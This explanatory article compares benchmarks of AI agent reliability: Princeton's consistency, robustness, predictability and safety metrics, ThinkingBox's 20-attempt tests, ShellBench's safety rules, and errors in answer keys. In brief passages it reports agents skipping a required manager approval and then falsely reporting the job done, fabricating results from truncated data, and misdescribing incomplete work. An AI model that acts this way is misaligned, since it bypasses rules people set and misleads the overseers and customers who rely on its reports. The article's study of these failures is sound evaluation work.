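The last row shows why outcome consistency should be read together with the success rate. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 on every task would average about 0.49, because it gets the full score of 1 whenever all five runs happen to succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would still average 0.2.

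### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They defined twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
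| Robustness | Success kept when tools fail; when data formats and field names change; when somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

Each robustness metric is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability.

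Safety stays out of that average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the other 1% would still average well. Its score is

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations),

where a minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. Other runs used five rewordings of each task, broken tools, or renamed fields. After each run, the agent rated its own confidence, and a model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

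### What changed over two years of models

The 15 models were released over 24 months. Accuracy rose steadily in that time, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, even at temperature zero. Agents took a similar mix of actions from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of text and computing they used varied considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways, but a small model that fails the same tasks every time also scores well on this metric.

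Surprisingly, many models succeeded less often when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The newest models did modestly better.

Calibration improved noticeably, most clearly in the Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones, so users get little more help than before in choosing which research answers to check.

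Recent models also broke fewer rules. Most violations in the customer-service tasks had low or medium severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. A language model judged these runs, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact counts.

The team keeps an online dashboard, and Princeton University's *Key Findings* repeats the main conclusions that reliability still lags behind accuracy, consistency is low and discrimination has stalled. It puts more weight than the paper does on differences between kinds of task. An agent that is dependable on open-ended research can be undependable in structured customer service, and vice versa. This variation is a reason for caution about the study itself, which uses two benchmarks, with one harness for each and only 26 tasks in one of them.

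### Why broken tools hardly lowered the score

Rabanser and colleagues found fault robustness near its maximum for most models, which seems to conflict with most of the experiments on tool faults. Princeton University describes agents as handling technical failures gracefully, but when Kaynar and colleagues truncated the data, their agents fabricated results in 38.3% of runs. The studies introduced different faults at different rates and counted different outcomes.

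| Study | What goes wrong | How often | What the researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Service, login and tool-call faults | With a probability of 20% | Success rate with faults, divided by the normal rate |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Nine faults, including partial data | One planned fault per run | Correct answers, fabrications and honest failures |
| Kraishan | Three error messages and one altered result | Once per trial | Whether the agent notices, and whether the end state matches a clean run |
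| Zhu and colleagues | Error messages or wrong data, temporary or permanent | One fault condition per faulted run | Success |

Most of the Princeton faults produced visible errors, which agents handle much better than hidden ones. Each call also had only a 20% chance of a fault, so most calls were unaffected, and retrying a failed call would usually work unless the fault was designed to persist.

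The score also doesn't distinguish between an agent that admits failure and one that fabricates a result. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks normally and 63% with faults. Its fault robustness is 0.90, whether it admits failure in the failed runs or reports made-up totals like $38,450 in all of them.

The same ratio can be calculated for ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, where every faulted run was meant to encounter a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the Princeton models, completed 71.3% of the ToolMaze tasks with working tools. Its fault robustness was 0.84 for error messages that cleared on a retry, 0.42 for permanent ones, and about 0.10 for wrong data that a retry would have corrected. ToolMaze's prompt and its bug may have lowered these figures, but they can hardly explain a drop from near 1 to 0.10. A high fault-robustness score therefore means that the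 agent loses few successes to occasional visible faults, but it isn't evidence of how the agent handles truncated tables.

### Twenty attempts at the same business task

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a test environment that evaluates agents by the records they leave behind. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

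Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used ThinkingBox to test 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Every model attempted every task 20 times, which makes 10,140 runs per model. A run works like this:

1. The harness loads a fresh copy of the invented company's records, so that no earlier attempt can affect the result.
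2. The agent receives the customer's request and a written policy, which runs to 3,684 words for the travel company.
3. A second model plays the customer. It reveals facts such as a booking reference only when the agent asks for them.
4. The agent reads and changes the records through its tools.
5. Software compares the final records with the required ones. The run fails if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary.

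A simpler test would check the tool calls. Microsoft's example requires four named calls in a fixed order, starting with the booking and ending with the support ticket. It would reject an agent that sensibly read the ticket first. It would also pass an agent that made all four calls but entered the wrong room preference, because it checks only the names of the calls.

Checking the records also catches changes the agent should not have made. In an example from *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026), a traveller wants to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, skipped the approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It changed the room, issued a refund, closed the ticket and told the traveller everything was done.

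These are the results for six models. The figures for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 are from Microsoft's first post about the benchmark. (The later paper gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of 32.1%.)

| Model | Success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
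| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same success rate, and the difference is well within the margin of error. But according to the published figures, Opus 5 passed 241 tasks on every attempt, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4's 128. Opus 5 succeeded in about 36% of its attempts at the other 266 tasks. GPT-5.4 never passed 45 tasks and succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the remaining 334. A company could test both agents in advance and give Opus 5 the tasks it always passes. This would help less with GPT-5.4, which passes far more of the tasks only some of the time.

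GPT-5.4 looks much better when retries aren't penalized, since it passed 91.1% of the tasks at least once. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% at least once, but only about one task in nine on every attempt.

Twenty successes do not prove that an agent can safely do a task unsupervised. An agent that fails 3% of the time has a better than even chance of passing all 20 attempts. Some of the variation between attempts comes from the test itself, because the model playing the customer can word its replies differently each time.

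Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models by what their traces contained. On average, the agent did not recover from a tool error, a refused action or an unsuccessful lookup in 79.9% of these runs. It made a wrong change in another 10.3%, left the customer with an incomplete or contradictory answer in 7.0%, and never attempted a change in 2.9%.

Nobody had broken these tools on purpose, so the 79.9% is hard to reconcile with fault robustness near its maximum. The kind of error probably explains much of the gap. If a tool rejects a room change because the agent skipped an earlier step, retrying does not help, and the agent has to work out what it missed. The researchers also used fixed rules to give each run a single label, and they warn that the label describes what the trace contains, which may not be what caused the failure. A run with one failed lookup could have failed for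 another reason.

### Correct work that breaks a rule

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard to everyday errands. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A model grades 90 of the tasks, and code tests grade the other ten. In each of the 90, the agent gets a short request and a folder of files such as emails, receipts and calendar exports, some of them out of date or contradictory. The median folder has 188 files. These 90 tasks have 340 criteria for correct work and 381 for safety, and the agent has to meet every one that applies to its task.

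*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports results from 53,100 runs by 12 models in five harnesses. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its runs. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times.

The agent met all the correctness requirements in 26,151 of the runs but broke a safety rule in 2,589 of those (9.9%), according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). That leaves 23,562 full passes, or 44.4% of all runs, which matches the 12 models' published pass rates combined. A benchmark that checked only for correctness would have reported a 49.2% pass rate.

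One task asked the agent to reconcile freight invoices. In 214 of 531 runs (40.3%), it broke a safety rule about payments, for example by recommending that the company pay an invoice twice or pay an inflated amount. An accountant would probably call some of these simply errors. The safety criteria also cover everyday duties, and one agent failed because it hadn't arranged a child's pickup from school.

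The strict standard can make agents look worse than many users would judge them. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that suited a group's budget, diets and travel times, and to name the files that settled the budget and timing. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed, and 331 failed solely because the answer did not name the files. That omission matters little to a user who only wants a restaurant, but a user who wants to check the choice has to search the folder again. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that omissions accounted for 51% of all failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found the missing information.

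Some of the inconsistency between runs comes from the grader. EconoTimes reports that when the judging model graded 40 unchanged submissions several times, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also took the test and came third.

Koc and colleagues have since extended the study to 84,600 runs and 19 models. The highest score is still 62.5%. Among the five best models, scores now vary slightly more between harnesses (a median spread of 9.6 percentage points) than between models (7.9 points). GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, passed 64.7% of runs in one harness and 53.2% in another. A company that uses a different harness from the one in a published test may therefore get a success rate several points higher or lower.

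### When the answer key is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. They also compared the agents' results on the remaining 26 tasks with their results on all 50. Every agent was clearly more accurate on the 26 tasks, and nearly all also scored better on predictability and safety, with the largest improvement in calibration.

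A faulty answer key can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent solves 90% of its tasks and always states 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the key rejects the correct answer to 10 of the 50 tasks. The agent's behavior is unchanged, but its measured success rate falls to 0.9 × 40/50, or 72%, and its measured calibration error is 0.18. If all 24 faulty tasks rejected correct answers, the measured success rate would be 47% and the error 0.43.

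Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean tasks, perhaps because of how they are calculated. If an agent gives the same correct answer five times but the answer key is wrong, it fails all five times, which counts as perfect consistency. Robustness is the ratio of success rates with and without faults, and a wrong key lowers both rates, so much of the effect cancels out.

The same mistake would distort a test of agents' final reports. If the agent cancels the right flight and says so, but the answer key lists a different flight, the test counts a true report as a false claim of success. Researchers who study overconfidence or misreporting therefore need a more accurate answer key than those who only want to rank models, since a faulty task that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking.

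One drawback of the repair is that each of the 26 tasks is worth almost four percentage points, so one unusual task can noticeably change a model's score.

### Will more capable models solve the problem?

Perhaps none of this needs separate measurement, because agents that succeed often enough will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection, and taken to the limit it is correct. If an agent's average success rate is s, the share of tasks it can expect to pass k times out of k lies between sᵏ, when all tasks are equally hard for it, and s, when it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. For 20 attempts:

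| Average success rate | Lowest share passed all 20 times | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 0.03% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

An agent with a 99.9% success rate can hardly be inconsistent. But an agent with a 90% rate could still fail at least once on most tasks when each is run repeatedly, and a rate of 66.5%, which Claude Opus 5 scored on ThinkingBox, is almost no guide to whether an agent would get the same result again on the same task.

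Some evidence suggests that reliability rises with capability. Calibration and rule-following improved over the 24 months of the Princeton study, and reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 13.8% of tasks all 20 times, while Opus 5 passed 47.5%. Developers' own evaluations also show that recent models misreport failing tests far less often than earlier ones.

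Other results count against the objection. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about equally capable on ThinkingBox, but one is nearly twice as repeatable. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve along with accuracy. Newer models do not always have higher success rates, either. In the extended ShellBench results, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58.8% of its runs, compared with 62.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 6.7 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. On ThinkingBox, GPT-6 Astra (58.3%) did worse than GPT-5.4 (65.4%). The test settings may have contributed, since Li and colleagues ran these models at medium reasoning effort and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, which could hold back a model that reasons at length.

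Rabanser and colleagues reply that capability and reliability are independent, so a capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be reliable within its limits. They also note that calibration and safety have improved while consistency and discrimination have hardly changed. This suggests to them that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety. On this view, systems become reliable only if developers work on reliability directly.

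Calling reliability "independent" of accuracy is too strong, even for the paper's own metrics. For an agent that succeeds more than half the time and always states its true success rate, every gain in accuracy also improves the Brier score, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score. Below 50%, gains in accuracy can lower the reliability scores. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on outcome consistency, and the score rises again only as the agent improves further. Some of the apparent stall in reliability may therefore come from agents that have progressed from consistent failure to occasional success. The comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is better evidence for the reply, because their success rates are almost the same.

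Microsoft has tried training an agent directly on the ThinkingBox check. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, practised on 187 tasks from outside the benchmark and earned a reward only when the final records were right. After 50 training steps, it left the $1,450 booking alone in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107, Jaloza reports. (Li and colleagues' figure for the untrained model implies about 55, which would make the gain smaller but still large.)

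The developers aimed for a dependable end state and the agent reached one more often, but this doesn't clearly support the reply. The agent's ordinary success rate also rose, from 51.7% to 60.8%, and its repeatability seems to have increased by about as much as that improvement would normally bring. It passed 21% of tasks all 20 times, which is between the shares for Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.4, whose success rates are just below and just above its own. To show a separate gain in repeatability, an experiment would have to raise it while the success rate stayed the same.

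A higher score also means fewer failures only of the kinds that the benchmark counts. In 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the agent's closing message doesn't affect the result, so an agent could pass all 477 and still misdescribe its work. In OverclaimBench, strong models from 2026 misdescribed their work in most of the incomplete reviews. Similarly, a perfect score on tasks with working tools would not show what an agent does when a database returns only 25 of 40 invoices.
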